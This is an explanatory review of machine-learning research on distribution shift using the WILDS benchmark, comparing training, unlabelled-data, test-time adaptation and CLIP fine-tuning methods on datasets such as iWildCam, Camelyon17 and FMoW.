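WILDS set rules to keep differences in data, network or luck from being mistaken for better training. The main leaderboard was for methods that used the supplied data and each dataset's default network. Entries that used other networks or extra pretraining data went on a separate leaderboard, because their gains could come from the additional data.

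Most datasets required three runs with different random seeds. Camelyon17 required ten, and CivilComments required five because its smallest groups make the score noisy. The rule against making decisions with the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set matters most for datasets with few test domains, where repeated testing could produce a method that suits one domain, such as a particular hospital.

Koh and colleagues also encouraged developers to report ID scores alongside OOD scores. Models that do better on familiar data often do better on new domains too, so a higher OOD score may reflect a generally better model rather than one less affected by the shift. The gap between the two scores is also misleading by itself. On iWildCam, the gap was 16.0 points with ERM and 10.7 with CORAL, but about two thirds of that reduction came from CORAL's lower score at familiar cameras. IRM's gap was only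 7.3 points because it did badly at both familiar and new cameras.

The team asked for results on every WILDS dataset to which a method applies. It did not expect one method to work on all of them, and said that a large improvement on a single type of shift would still be a substantial advance.

### Later training methods

Researchers soon tried other ways to use the domain labels. Fish trains the network so that the domains' gradients (the directions in which each domain's loss would change the network) point in similar directions. LISA trains on blends of two examples with either the same label and different domains or the same domain and different labels. PAIR looks for a balance between the ordinary loss and penalties like IRM's, so researchers do not have to fix λ in advance. FeAT trains the network in rounds so that it learns new features while keeping the useful ones it already has.

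These methods did not help on every dataset. Fish did better than ERM on CivilComments but worse on iWildCam, and LISA did not beat ERM on the later satellite images in Wild-Time.

Recent gains also vary between datasets. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) presents DCCL, which trains a network to give similar features to images of the same class, including images from different domains. The paper compares it with ERM and with PCL, an earlier method of the same kind, all using a pretrained ResNet-50:

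| Method | Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | iWildCam, macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.7 | 31.3 |
| PCL | 91.2 | 30.2 |
| DCCL | 96.7 | 32.7 |

DCCL gained 8.0 points on Camelyon17 but only 1.4 on iWildCam, which is about one standard deviation between ERM runs in the 2021 results. PCL scored higher than ERM on Camelyon17 but lower on iWildCam. The Camelyon17 scores are not comparable with the official ones, because the official rules require a network trained from scratch. ERM scored 18.4 points higher than in the 2021 results, so the change in set-up seems to have mattered more than the new training method.

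Some researchers now question whether a model should rely only on patterns that hold in every domain. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) starts from the idea that a useful pattern may hold at only some cameras. Its method, MESSI, uses a network with several specialized parts, called experts, so that different experts can learn patterns shared by different groups of cameras. The iWildCam experiment follows the WILDS practice of choosing models on the OOD validation set, but it compares MESSI with only two other mixture-of-experts methods and uses a lighter set-up than the official one. The paper therefore presents the scores as a controlled comparison rather than as leaderboard results.

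*Chaos Is a LADDER* also relies less on patterns that hold in every domain. Its method uses unlabelled test images to identify the training domains most similar to the test domain, then gives those domains more weight. Its iWildCam experiment uses 64 cameras as training domains, while the official training set has 243, so its scores are not directly comparable with the official ones either.

Filtering can also remove the hardest part of a task. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) trains models to give each input a small set of possible labels that reliably includes the right one in new domains. Its SET-COVER method included the right label more often than ordinary predictions did, and its sets were much smaller than a rival method's. But the experiments excluded every combination of domain and label with fewer than 100 examples. On iWildCam, that rule would remove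 many of the rare species, which macro F1 is meant to weight as heavily as common ones. On Amazon, if each reviewer were a domain, it would remove the entire official test set, where each person has only 75 reviews.

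## Adapting with unlabelled data

Labelled examples from a new hospital or camera are expensive, but unlabelled ones are often free, and they show how the new data differ from the old. Unsupervised adaptation uses them to make a model work better in the new conditions. The WILDS extension added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets so that researchers could test this on real shifts. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with seven methods that use unlabelled data. Two of the seven helped on the tissue slides and the later satellite images, but none gave a clear gain on the other datasets.

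### Which domains the unlabelled data come from

The team left out Py150, because the label is the next token and so always comes with the code, and RxRx1, because unlabelled images are not usually available for that task.

The extension sorts domains into four types. Source domains supply the labelled training data, validation domains supply the labelled data for choosing settings, and target domains supply the labelled test set. Extra domains have no labelled data at all. Unlabelled examples can come from any of the four types:

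| Dataset | Source | Extra | Validation | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | – | 819,120 | – | – |
| Camelyon17 | 1,799,247 | – | 600,030 | 600,030 |
| FMoW | 11,948 | – | 155,313 | 173,208 |
| PovertyMap (first fold) | 181,948 | – | 24,173 | 55,275 |
| Amazon | – | 2,927,841 | 266,066 | 268,761 |
| CivilComments | – | 1,551,515 | – | – |
| GlobalWheat | 5,997 | 42,445 | 2,000 | 8,997 |
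| OGB-MolPCBA | 4,052,627 | – | 430,325 | 517,048 |

The unlabelled data never includes the examples a model is scored on. For Camelyon17, the unlabelled patches come from 90 further slides per hospital, so a model can learn how the test hospital's slides look without training on the test slides. For FMoW, the unlabelled images include some from the test years, but none from the places in the test set.

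The team tried to supply only unlabelled data that a developer could realistically get. Hospitals accumulate unlabelled slides in their normal work, satellite images cover every country, and most camera traps have no labelled photos. iWildCam's unlabelled photos come from 3,215 extra cameras. They show what camera-trap photos look like in general, but none were taken by the 48 test cameras.

Amazon is less realistic, because the team had to remove the reviews' star ratings to make them unlabelled.

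### How the seven methods work

DANN and CORAL try to make labelled and unlabelled examples look alike to the model. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains three parts together:

1. A feature network turns each input into a list of features.
2. A classifier predicts the label from the features of the labelled examples.
3. A discriminator guesses from the features whether an example came from the labelled or the unlabelled set.

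The discriminator learns to lower its own loss, while the feature network and the classifier minimize

average labelled loss − λ × discriminator's loss

Because of the minus sign, training pushes the feature network to increase the discriminator's error. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the features no longer identify which set an example came from.

CORAL, which has no discriminator, uses the same penalty on differences in means and covariances as in the 2021 experiments, but applies it between labelled and unlabelled examples rather than between training domains.

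Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student are self-training methods, which use a model's own predictions as labels. In Pseudo-Label, the current model predicts a class for each unlabelled example in a batch. The method treats the prediction as the true label if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, which the team set between 0.7 and 0.95, and otherwise ignores the example. Early predictions are mostly wrong, so the weight of the unlabelled examples rises from zero to its full value over the first 40% of training.

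FixMatch makes two copies of each unlabelled image. The weak copy is at most mirrored. The strong copy also undergoes two random changes, for example to its colours or angle, and has a patch blanked out. If the model's prediction for the weak copy is confident enough, that prediction becomes the pseudo-label for the strong copy, so the model learns to give the same answer despite the changes.

Noisy Student updates its pseudo-labels much more slowly:

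1. Train a "teacher" model on the labelled data until it stops improving.
2. Use the teacher to label all the unlabelled images, and keep these labels fixed.
3. Train a "student" model on both sets, with strong alterations to the images and a random half of its final features switched off at each step.
4. Make the student the new teacher, and repeat steps 2 and 3 once.

It has no confidence threshold, so the student also learns from the teacher's doubtful guesses.

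SwAV and masked language modelling use the unlabelled data for further pretraining. SwAV makes several altered crops of each image, groups crops with similar features into clusters, and trains the network to put crops of the same image into the same cluster. The team then gave the network a new final layer and fine-tuned it on the labelled images with ERM.

Masked language modelling is the equivalent for text. It trains the model to recover a random 15% of the tokens, most of which are hidden. The model is then fine-tuned on the labelled text.

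### How the team compared them

In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues used one type of unlabelled data for each dataset, choosing target data where it existed and extra data for iWildCam and CivilComments. This came to about 4 million of the 14.5 million new examples.

The team trained every method, including ERM, with the strong augmentations described above on the photos, slides and satellite images. Otherwise, a benefit of augmentation could have been mistaken for a benefit of unlabelled data. The team did not augment text, molecules or wheat images. Cropping a wheat photo, for instance, can remove some of the boxes the model should find.

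For each method and dataset, the team tried ten random combinations of settings and chose among them using the out-of-distribution validation set, as in 2021. It did not tune SwAV or masked language modelling during pretraining. The team made more than 600 runs, which took 7,000 hours on V100 graphics processors.

Methods trained with unlabelled data used about twice as much compute as ERM, but most of it went on the unlabelled examples. DANN, CORAL and the self-training methods therefore made fewer passes through the labelled examples. On Camelyon17, they made two to five passes, compared with ten for ERM.

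### Results under the shift

The table gives the official score on each OOD test set. PovertyMap's scores are correlations and the others are percentages.

| Method | iWildCam2020 | Camelyon17 | FMoW | PovertyMap | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no augmentation | 30.6 | 70.8 | 33.7 | 0.50 | 54.2 |
| ERM, augmentation | 32.2 | 82.0 | 34.8 | 0.49 | – |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 77.9 | 34.1 | 0.36 | 53.3 |
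| DANN | 31.9 | 68.4 | 34.6 | 0.33 | 53.3 |
| Pseudo-Label | 30.3 | 67.7 | 33.7 | – | 52.3 |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 71.0 | 32.1 | 0.30 | – |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 86.7 | 37.8 | 0.42 | – |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 91.4 | 36.3 | 0.45 | – |
| Masked language modelling | – | – | – | – | 53.9 |

On Camelyon17, augmentation alone raised accuracy by 11.2 points, probably in large part because its random colour changes imitate differences in staining. SwAV added another 9.4 points, which brought accuracy at the test hospital to 91.4%, close to the 92.3% at the training hospitals. With ten runs per method, SwAV's lead over ERM is almost four times its standard error. Noisy Student's lead of 4.7 points is less certain, at about twice its standard error.

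Both methods also reduced the standard deviation between runs, from 7.4 points with ERM to 1.7 with Noisy Student and 2.0 with SwAV.

The other four methods did worse than ERM at the test hospital. Pseudo-Label reached 91.3% at the training hospitals, slightly above ERM's 90.6%, but only 67.7% at the test hospital. A model that mistakes the test hospital's pale normal tissue for tumour will pseudo-label it as tumour and then train on those wrong labels.

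On FMoW, Noisy Student raised accuracy in the worst region by 3.0 points, about three times the standard error. SwAV's gain of 1.5 points could be due to chance. No method beat ERM on iWildCam, although Noisy Student and DANN came within 0.3 points of it.

Every method scored below ERM on PovertyMap. SwAV scored 0.04 lower, a small gap compared with the spread across folds, but DANN, CORAL and FixMatch scored between 0.13 and 0.19 lower. They also did worse in the training countries, where FixMatch's correlation was 0.54 and ERM's was 0.66. The methods therefore made the model's wealth estimates worse in general, not only in new countries.

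Unlabelled data did not improve results for wheat or molecules either. On GlobalWheat, ERM scored 50.5%, Noisy Student 49.3% and Pseudo-Label 42.7%. On CivilComments, ERM with equal sampling of toxic and non-toxic comments reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.6%, compared with 66.9% for Pseudo-Label and 65.7% for masked language modelling. These CivilComments differences could easily be due to chance.

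### Checking the code on DomainNet

Such poor results could have come from faulty implementations. To rule this out, the team ran the image methods on DomainNet, a standard test in which a model learns from labelled photographs and has to recognize the same kinds of object in sketches. The table gives each method's gain or loss in percentage points relative to ERM with augmentation:

| Method | DomainNet | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam2020 |
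|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| DANN | +3.5 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Pseudo-Label | +0.2 | −14.3 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| FixMatch | +14.3 | −11.0 | −2.7 | −1.2 |
| Noisy Student | +3.8 | +4.7 | +3.0 | −0.1 |
| SwAV | +2.3 | +9.4 | +1.5 | −3.2 |

Every method except CORAL beat ERM on DomainNet, though Pseudo-Label's lead is too small to be meaningful. FixMatch's 50.2% was higher than the 45.3% in earlier work by another group, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain its failure on WILDS. The method that gained most on sketches lost 11 points on tissue slides, which is strong evidence that success on one kind of shift does not necessarily carry over to another.

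However, some of the contrast between the benchmarks may come from the tuning, which favoured DomainNet. Following common practice, the team tuned the DomainNet runs with labels from the sketches themselves, but it tuned the WILDS runs with labels from other hospitals, years or cameras.

### How much there was to gain

For four datasets, the "unlabelled" examples do have labels, which the team had hidden. Sagawa and colleagues revealed them and trained ERM on everything, to see how well self-training might do if every pseudo-label were correct:

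| Dataset | ERM | ERM with hidden labels | Possible gain | Best gain without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 34.8 | 58.7 | 23.9 | 3.0 |
| iWildCam2020 | 32.2 | 44.0 | 11.8 | None |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 69.4 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | 54.2 | 56.4 | 2.2 | None |

Noisy Student thus recovered about an eighth of the possible gain on FMoW. The images contain much more useful information than any of the methods extracted.

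These figures are informal ceilings, since a larger network or a different kind of method could exceed them. They also combine two benefits of the hidden labels, which come from new domains and enlarge the labelled set. On FMoW the training set more than triples, from 76,863 images to about 250,000. In Koh and colleagues' mixed-to-test comparison, which did not enlarge the training set, accuracy in the worst region reached 48.6%. That experiment also did not use strong augmentation, so size is not the only difference, but the larger training set probably accounts for part of the 58.7%.

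The iWildCam ceiling also benefits from information that self-training lacks. Of the 819,120 extra photos, 108,452 show species absent from the labelled training and test sets. The team could remove these photos for the ceiling only because it knew their labels, and the other methods trained on them. A model cannot correctly pseudo-label a species it has never learned to name, so if it labelled every photo, at least 13% of its pseudo-labels would be wrong.

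### Why most methods failed

Sagawa and colleagues point out that the successful methods depend heavily on data augmentation, which researchers have developed mainly for photographs. This fits the failures on molecules and wheat, where the team ran Noisy Student without augmentation. It also fits the PovertyMap results, where augmentation alone did not improve ERM. Few researchers have studied which augmentations suit PovertyMap's eight-channel images.

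Augmentation alone is not enough, though. FixMatch used the same augmentations as Noisy Student and still lost 11 points on Camelyon17. The team suspects that FixMatch and Pseudo-Label do poorly because they start using pseudo-labels before the model is accurate and revise them with every batch, whereas Noisy Student takes them from a fully trained teacher. But the methods also differ in their confidence thresholds and in the features they switch off, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing. FixMatch also succeeded on DomainNet, so early pseudo-labels are not always harmful.

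A mismatch in label proportions may have hurt DANN and CORAL on Camelyon17. Half of the labelled patches contain tumour, but probably only about 5% of the unlabelled patches do, because the team drew those at random. Suppose a feature equals 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue. Its mean is 0.5 in the labelled set and 0.05 in the unlabelled set, and CORAL penalizes that difference, although a tumour detector needs the feature. DANN's discriminator could use the same difference to tell the sets apart, which would train the network to remove it. The mismatch can't fully explain the poor results, because both methods also did badly on PovertyMap, whose unlabelled images come from near the surveyed places.

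In regression tasks such as PovertyMap, the model predicts a number without a confidence score that could be used to filter out bad predictions. The team's version of FixMatch therefore trained on every prediction, however poor. This doesn't explain SwAV's result, because SwAV doesn't use predicted wealth.

The methods are also hard to tune because they have more settings than ERM, their results depend strongly on those settings, and a developer has no target labels to choose them with. Ten random combinations cover few of the possibilities when three or four settings vary at once. The team suggests using the unlabelled target data for tuning as well as training.

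*Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) tries this on Camelyon17. It fine-tunes one model on the training hospitals and saves a version after each pass through the data. A second model, fine-tuned on separate patches from the same hospitals, then labels the test hospital's patches, and the paper uses these pseudo-labels to choose which version to keep. In the first run, the loss on held-out patches from the training hospitals kept falling until the eighth pass, by which time the model had overfitted to features specific to those hospitals. A developer relying only on that loss would have stopped training too late. However, the second model learned from the same three hospitals, so it could share the first one's mistakes.

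The two text datasets had little to gain from unlabelled data. Even training on the true star ratings of 268,761 reviews by the test reviewers raised accuracy at the 10th percentile by only 2.2 points, and training on the ratings of 2.9 million reviews by other people raised it by 0.5. The scores depend on the groups or reviewers for which the model is least accurate, and more data of the same kind does not necessarily help them. The language model's original pretraining text may also have resembled online comments and reviews already, which would leave less for further pretraining to add.

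On iWildCam, the training, unlabelled and test photos each come from different cameras. A method has to transfer from the training cameras to those that took the unlabelled photos, and then to the test cameras. By contrast, the original FixMatch experiments used labelled and unlabelled images from the same source.

In *Connect Later* (2024), SwAV pretraining raised accuracy at Camelyon17's test hospital from 65.2% to 91.4%, but macro F1 at iWildCam's new cameras only from 30.4% to 31.2%. The paper suggests that this is because SwAV's standard alterations connect the domains better in some tasks than in others.

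According to the theory it draws on, random alterations should make two images of the same class from different domains easier to confuse than two images that differ in both class and domain. The same should hold for two images of different classes from the same domain. The network then learns class and domain as separate properties, and a classifier trained in one domain can work in another. *Towards Precision Photometric Type Ia Supernova Cosmology with Machine Learning* (2024), which is mainly about exploding stars, includes estimates of how easily such pairs are confused:

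| Pair of images | iWildCam2020 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, different domain | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Different class, same domain | 0.071 | 0.198 |
| Different class and domain | 0.076 | 0.152 |

Camelyon17 meets both conditions, and iWildCam fails the second by only 0.005. Because that margin is so small, the measurements are consistent with the explanation but don't support it strongly. If the explanation is right, alterations designed for camera traps could work better than the standard ones.

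### Okapi

Bartlett, Romiti and colleagues (2022) responded to these results in *Okapi*, arguing that methods that use unlabelled data can outperform ERM if they also use the domain labels. Sagawa and colleagues had treated all the unlabelled examples as one group, although WILDS records each example's domain, such as the camera that took a photo.

Okapi looks for similar examples from different domains and pulls their features together. A photo of a deer at one camera might be matched with a photo of a deer at another, and the network then learns to give both similar features despite the different backgrounds. For each photo in a batch, the method works as follows:

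1. Compute its features, and estimate from them which domain it comes from.
2. Discard the photo if its domain is too obvious, because a good match elsewhere is then unlikely.
3. Among recent photos from other domains, find those with the most similar features, skipping any whose estimated domain probabilities differ too much.
4. Add the distance between the photo's features and those of its matches to the ordinary labelled loss.

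The matching doesn't require pseudo-labels or altered images, so it also works for regression and text. The filters in steps 2 and 3 come from medical and social research, where statisticians pair people who received a treatment with similar people who did not.

They also replaced the standard image networks with ConvNeXt, a newer design, and reran ERM and FixMatch with it:

| Method | iWildCam2020, original network | iWildCam2020, ConvNeXt | PovertyMap, original network | PovertyMap, ConvNeXt |
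|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.2 | 33.3 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 35.2 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Okapi | – | 36.1 | – | 0.55 |

Okapi beat ERM on iWildCam by 2.8 points, about five times the standard error of that difference, so unlabelled photos from extra cameras can help. But FixMatch also beat ERM when it used the newer network, and Okapi's 0.9-point lead over FixMatch could be due to chance. The methods' earlier failure on iWildCam seems to have depended at least as much on the network as on how they used the photos.

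The other gains are less certain. On PovertyMap, Okapi's lead over ERM is 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 across folds. Without scores for each fold, a reader cannot tell whether the lead is consistent. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.7%, a gain of less than one standard error over five runs. Bartlett and colleagues tested three of the eight datasets.

### Adapting to each new domain after training

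The methods so far need their unlabelled data before training ends. If a sixth hospital wanted to use a SwAV model, the developer would have to pretrain again on that hospital's slides. Pretraining took about three days on four V100s for each WILDS dataset. With test-time adaptation, the developer trains the model once, and the model then adjusts to each new domain from a few unlabelled examples, such as the first 16 photos from a new camera.

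This lets the model see some photos from the test camera itself, unlike in the 2022 iWildCam experiments. It also requires the user to know which examples belong together, which is easy for cameras and hospitals but harder for a mixed stream of online comments.

*Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduces VDPG, a method that adapts to a new domain while keeping the underlying CLIP model fixed. A smaller network turns a few unlabelled images from the domain into a "prompt", a list of numbers that describes the domain. Another module then uses the prompt to adjust CLIP's features for every later image from that domain.

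The smaller networks learn this in rounds, using the training cameras. In each round, they receive some unlabelled photos from one camera and produce a prompt, and the loss measures how well the adjusted features classify other, labelled photos from the same camera. With ordinary training, the same networks reached a macro F1 of 32.4% at new cameras, below the 38.7% of a simple classifier on CLIP's features. Training in these rounds instead raised the score to 43.6%, and additional loss terms raised it to 45.5%.

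Chi and colleagues also used the unlabelled photos from WILDS 2.0. They trained the prompt network to produce similar prompts for photos from the same camera and different prompts for photos from different cameras. This required knowing only which camera took each photo, without guessing the species. It raised the score by one more point, to a final 46.5%.

The table compares VDPG with some other test-time methods and with models that do not adapt. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are two versions of CLIP's image network, and ViT-L/14 is the larger.

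| Method | Network | Adapts to the test domain | iWildCam2020, macro F1 (%) | FMoW, worst region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (2021) | Convolutional | No | 31.0 | 32.3 |
| MABN | Convolutional | Yes | 38.3 | 36.6 |
| ERM | ViT-B/16 | No | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| L2C | ViT-B/16 | Yes | 35.2 | 40.9 |
| DA-MergeLoRA | ViT-B/16 | Yes | 33.6 | 52.3 |
| Proposal2Adapter | ViT-B/16 | Yes | 39.2 | 46.5 |
| FLYP | ViT-L/14 | No | 41.9 | 46.0 |
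| VDPG | ViT-L/14 | Yes | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| L2C | ViT-L/14 | Yes | 48.6 | 46.7 |

MABN adjusts only the parts of a network that rescale its features, and it beat ERM on both datasets without using CLIP. On Camelyon17, MABN reached 92.4%, about the same as SwAV, and VDPG reached 96.0%. Test-time adaptation has therefore helped on iWildCam, where the methods of 2022 did not.

The choice of network also has a large effect. With the larger network, L2C, from *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025), has the highest iWildCam score in the table, but with the smaller one it only matches ERM. On FMoW, VDPG and L2C barely improve on FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP and does no adaptation, so most of their advantage over the 2021 baseline comes from CLIP.

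DA-MergeLoRA trains a small set of weight changes, called an adapter, for each training domain and uses the unlabelled images to decide how to blend the adapters. It scored about 13 points higher than ERM on FMoW but lower on iWildCam. Its FMoW score of 52.3% is below the 55.8% that Crasto and Rolf reached with exact coordinates and no unlabelled images.

Most of these papers also report PovertyMap results, but they use only three of the eight channels, and some use only one of the five folds. Those scores are not comparable with the official ones.

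### What the adaptation depends on

In *Proposal2Adapter*, Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen (2026) generated an adapter for a new camera from 16 unlabelled images, without any further training at that camera. They compared two ways of combining the images. One makes an adapter from each image and averages the adapters. The other averages summaries of the images and makes a single adapter from the result. The second scored 1.4 points higher on iWildCam (39.2% against 37.8%), which could be due to chance.

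Both versions needed only a few photos from the new camera to adapt, keeping 97% of their score with four photos and 87% with one.

The photos have to come from the right camera, however. When the researchers supplied photos from another camera, macro F1 dropped by more than 20 points, to about 17%. That is less than half of the same network's score without adaptation, so mixing up memory cards could do more harm than not adapting the model. The size of the drop is good evidence that the method relies on information about the particular camera. This may include which animals live nearby as well as the background and the light, since the sample photos can show all of these.

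A model also has to train on many domains before it can adapt well. Training on 212 cameras instead of 53 raised macro F1 by 11.4 points. The extra cameras hardly changed scores when the model was given photos from the wrong camera, so almost all of the gain came from better use of the matching photos. Learning to adapt may therefore be harder for medical images, where a developer might have data from only three hospitals.

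*Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) adapts models to each of Camelyon17's five hospitals separately, rather than to a single test hospital, and does so with five kinds of network. Its starting model was trained on PatchCamelyon, a set of patches from an earlier competition. Two of the five hospitals supplied that competition's slides, so only three are new to the model.

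Kamakshidasan and colleagues also revealed the hidden labels of 1,264 extra iWildCam cameras and added these cameras to the practice rounds. The score of the version that averages adapters rose from 37.8% to 44.4%, and that of the other version rose from 39.2% to 43.6%. With the larger CLIP network, the first version's score rose by 4.4 points, from 44.9% to 49.3%. VDPG, on the same network, gained only one point from the extra cameras' photos without their labels. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but labels from more cameras seem to help much more than the photos alone.

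## Using pretrained models and tailored augmentation

In the adaptation experiments, switching to CLIP often raised scores more than the adaptation method did. Researchers have also worked on improving on ERM without any data from the new domain. Some try to fine-tune a broadly pretrained model without losing what it learned in pretraining. Others alter the training images so that they vary the way new domains do.

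### How fine-tuning can damage good features

CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", without training on the task. It compares an image with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption fits best. This works badly on WILDS. The smaller CLIP network, ViT-B/16, has a macro F1 of 11.0% on images from iWildCam's new cameras, so it needs labelled training photos.

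Developers usually train a pretrained model either by linear probing, which trains only the final layer, or by full fine-tuning, which updates the whole network. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on ten shifts in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar data (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate under shift (59.3% against 66.2%).

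An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model predicts

v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ come from pretraining and v is the final layer. The right answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has already set b₁ = b₂ = 1. In the training examples, x₂ happens to be 0 every time. Linear probing finds v = 2, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2, ending at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. It never changes b₂, because x₂ has no effect on the training loss. The model now fits every training example perfectly, but on new data it predicts 1.25x₂ instead of 2x₂.

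Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. They assume that the pretrained features are nearly ideal, that the new data vary in directions absent from the training data, and that the final layer starts from random values or zero. Under these conditions, fine-tuning does worse than linear probing at every step, so stopping early doesn't help. In their experiments, fine-tuning still did worse than linear probing (61.3% against 67.1%) even when they used the test labels to decide when to stop.

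Their remedy, LP-FT, does linear probing first and then fine-tunes the whole network. In the example, v would start at 2, so there would be no error to push b₁ out of place. LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% under the shift, better than either method alone.

### Averaging weights and keeping the captions

WiSE-FT, from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tunes the network and then averages its weights with the original ones:

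(1 − α) × pretrained weights + α × fine-tuned weights

The researchers recommend α = 0.5 when no better value is known. Averaging the weights works here because accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the pretrained and the fine-tuned weights, whereas averaging two networks trained from separate random starts would give a useless model.

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) instead averages the weights of many fine-tuned networks. Developers normally try dozens of settings and keep only the best model. A "greedy soup" starts with that model and tries the others from best to worst, adding each to the average only if validation accuracy does not fall. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than one of the original models.

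FLYP, from Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, keeps CLIP's original training objective. It turns each label into a caption and trains on batches of image-caption pairs. The loss for an image is

−log [exp(similarity to its own caption) / sum of exp(similarity to each caption in the batch)]

plus the same term with images and captions swapped. FLYP updates the text network as well as the image network.

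The table gives the scores on the official splits. FMoW's ID score is average accuracy and its OOD score is accuracy in the worst region, so the difference between them does not measure how much the shift lowers accuracy.

| Method | CLIP network | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | ViT-B/16 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Linear probing | ViT-B/16 | 44.5 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
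| Full fine-tuning | ViT-B/16 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| LP-FT | ViT-B/16 | 49.7 | 34.7 | 68.4 | 40.4 |
| FLYP | ViT-B/16 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |
| Zero-shot | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 15.1 | 15.5 | 28.0 | 23.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 52.1 | 39.9 | 73.3 | 46.0 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 55.8 | 46.1 | 73.0 | 49.5 |
| FLYP with averaging | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 59.9 | 46.0 | – | – |

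Linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning on both datasets, even under the shift. This is consistent with the theory, which requires good pretrained features, because CLIP's zero-shot scores suggest that its features suit these tasks poorly. Kumar and colleagues found that linear probing did better than full fine-tuning (36.6% against 32.0%) on a different split of the satellite images, with training in North America and testing in Africa and Europe.

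LP-FT did not improve OOD performance on iWildCam and improved it by 1.2 points on FMoW, which is about the size of the uncertainty. Goyal and colleagues started full fine-tuning from the caption-based final layer instead of a random one, which probably removed much of the problem LP-FT is meant to solve.

WiSE-FT gained 6.2 points at new cameras and 3.5 in the worst region, with almost no loss on familiar data. These gains are surprisingly large for averaging with a model that scores 15.5%, but they may not hold for every network. Goyal and colleagues found no gain on either dataset from averaging an ordinarily fine-tuned ViT-B/16 when they chose α on ID validation data. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports only limited OOD gains from WiSE-FT with that network.

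WiSE-FT reached 46.1% on iWildCam a year before FLYP's 46.0%, which Goyal and colleagues present as the highest score reported. FLYP did beat the top leaderboard entry, a soup of more than 70 models, which scored 57.6% at familiar cameras and 43.3% at new ones.

Nobody has fully explained FLYP's advantage. On iWildCam, replacing its loss with the usual classification loss lowered the OOD score by 0.6 points, and freezing the text network lowered it by 1.3. About a third of iWildCam photos are empty, so a batch contains many identical captions, and the loss pushes each empty photo away from the captions of the others. Removing such clashes on a set of tissue patches lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, even though they look like a flaw in the loss.

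### Altering only what misleads the model

Random crops and colour changes are the same for every dataset. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) instead ask which features vary between domains and which of those are worth keeping. In a camera's background, the habitat is worth keeping because an elephant is more likely in a dry savanna than in a Guatemalan forest. The exact position of two trees is not, because it doesn't help identify species at other cameras.

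The augmentation for iWildCam cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from another training camera, using only cameras that have also photographed that species. This changes the trees and rocks while roughly preserving the habitat. The augmentation for Camelyon17 randomly varies the colours of the two stains without changing the shapes of the cells.

| Training on iWildCam | ID macro F1 (%) | OOD macro F1 (%) |
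|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| Paste onto any background | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Paste onto backgrounds with the same species | 50.2 | 36.5 |

Most of the 6.3-point OOD gain comes from changing the background at all, and 1.8 points come from matching the new background to the animal's habitat. The best of the other methods tested reached 33.3%. In a third task, recognizing birds in recordings from new microphones, pasting calls only onto recordings from the same region scored 37.8%, while pasting them onto any recording scored 33.7%.

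On Camelyon17, varying the stain raised accuracy at the test hospital to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative. The gap is partly due to a weak alternative, since Sagawa and colleagues had reached 82.0% with generic augmentation. Varying the stain still came close to SwAV's 91.4%, and it required no slides from the test hospital.

Gao and colleagues support the approach with a linear model. Let D be the number of training domains and p the number of features that vary between domains. C is the extra error, compared with the best possible model, of a model that ignores all p of them. With unlimited examples from each domain, they prove the following:

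- Without augmentation, or with generic augmentation, the expected extra error is at least C × (1 − D/p) when D is smaller than p.
- With augmentation that randomizes all p features, it is exactly C, however many domains there are.
- With targeted augmentation, it shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D once D is large compared with the number of useful features.

More photos from the same cameras therefore do not solve the problem. With too few cameras, a model can memorize which rocks go with which habitat, and only new cameras break that association. One of the paper's simulations has 505 features, of which 5 are useful and 500 are misleading. With 243 training domains, the number of training cameras in iWildCam, the first bound is (1 − 243/505)C, or about 52% of C.

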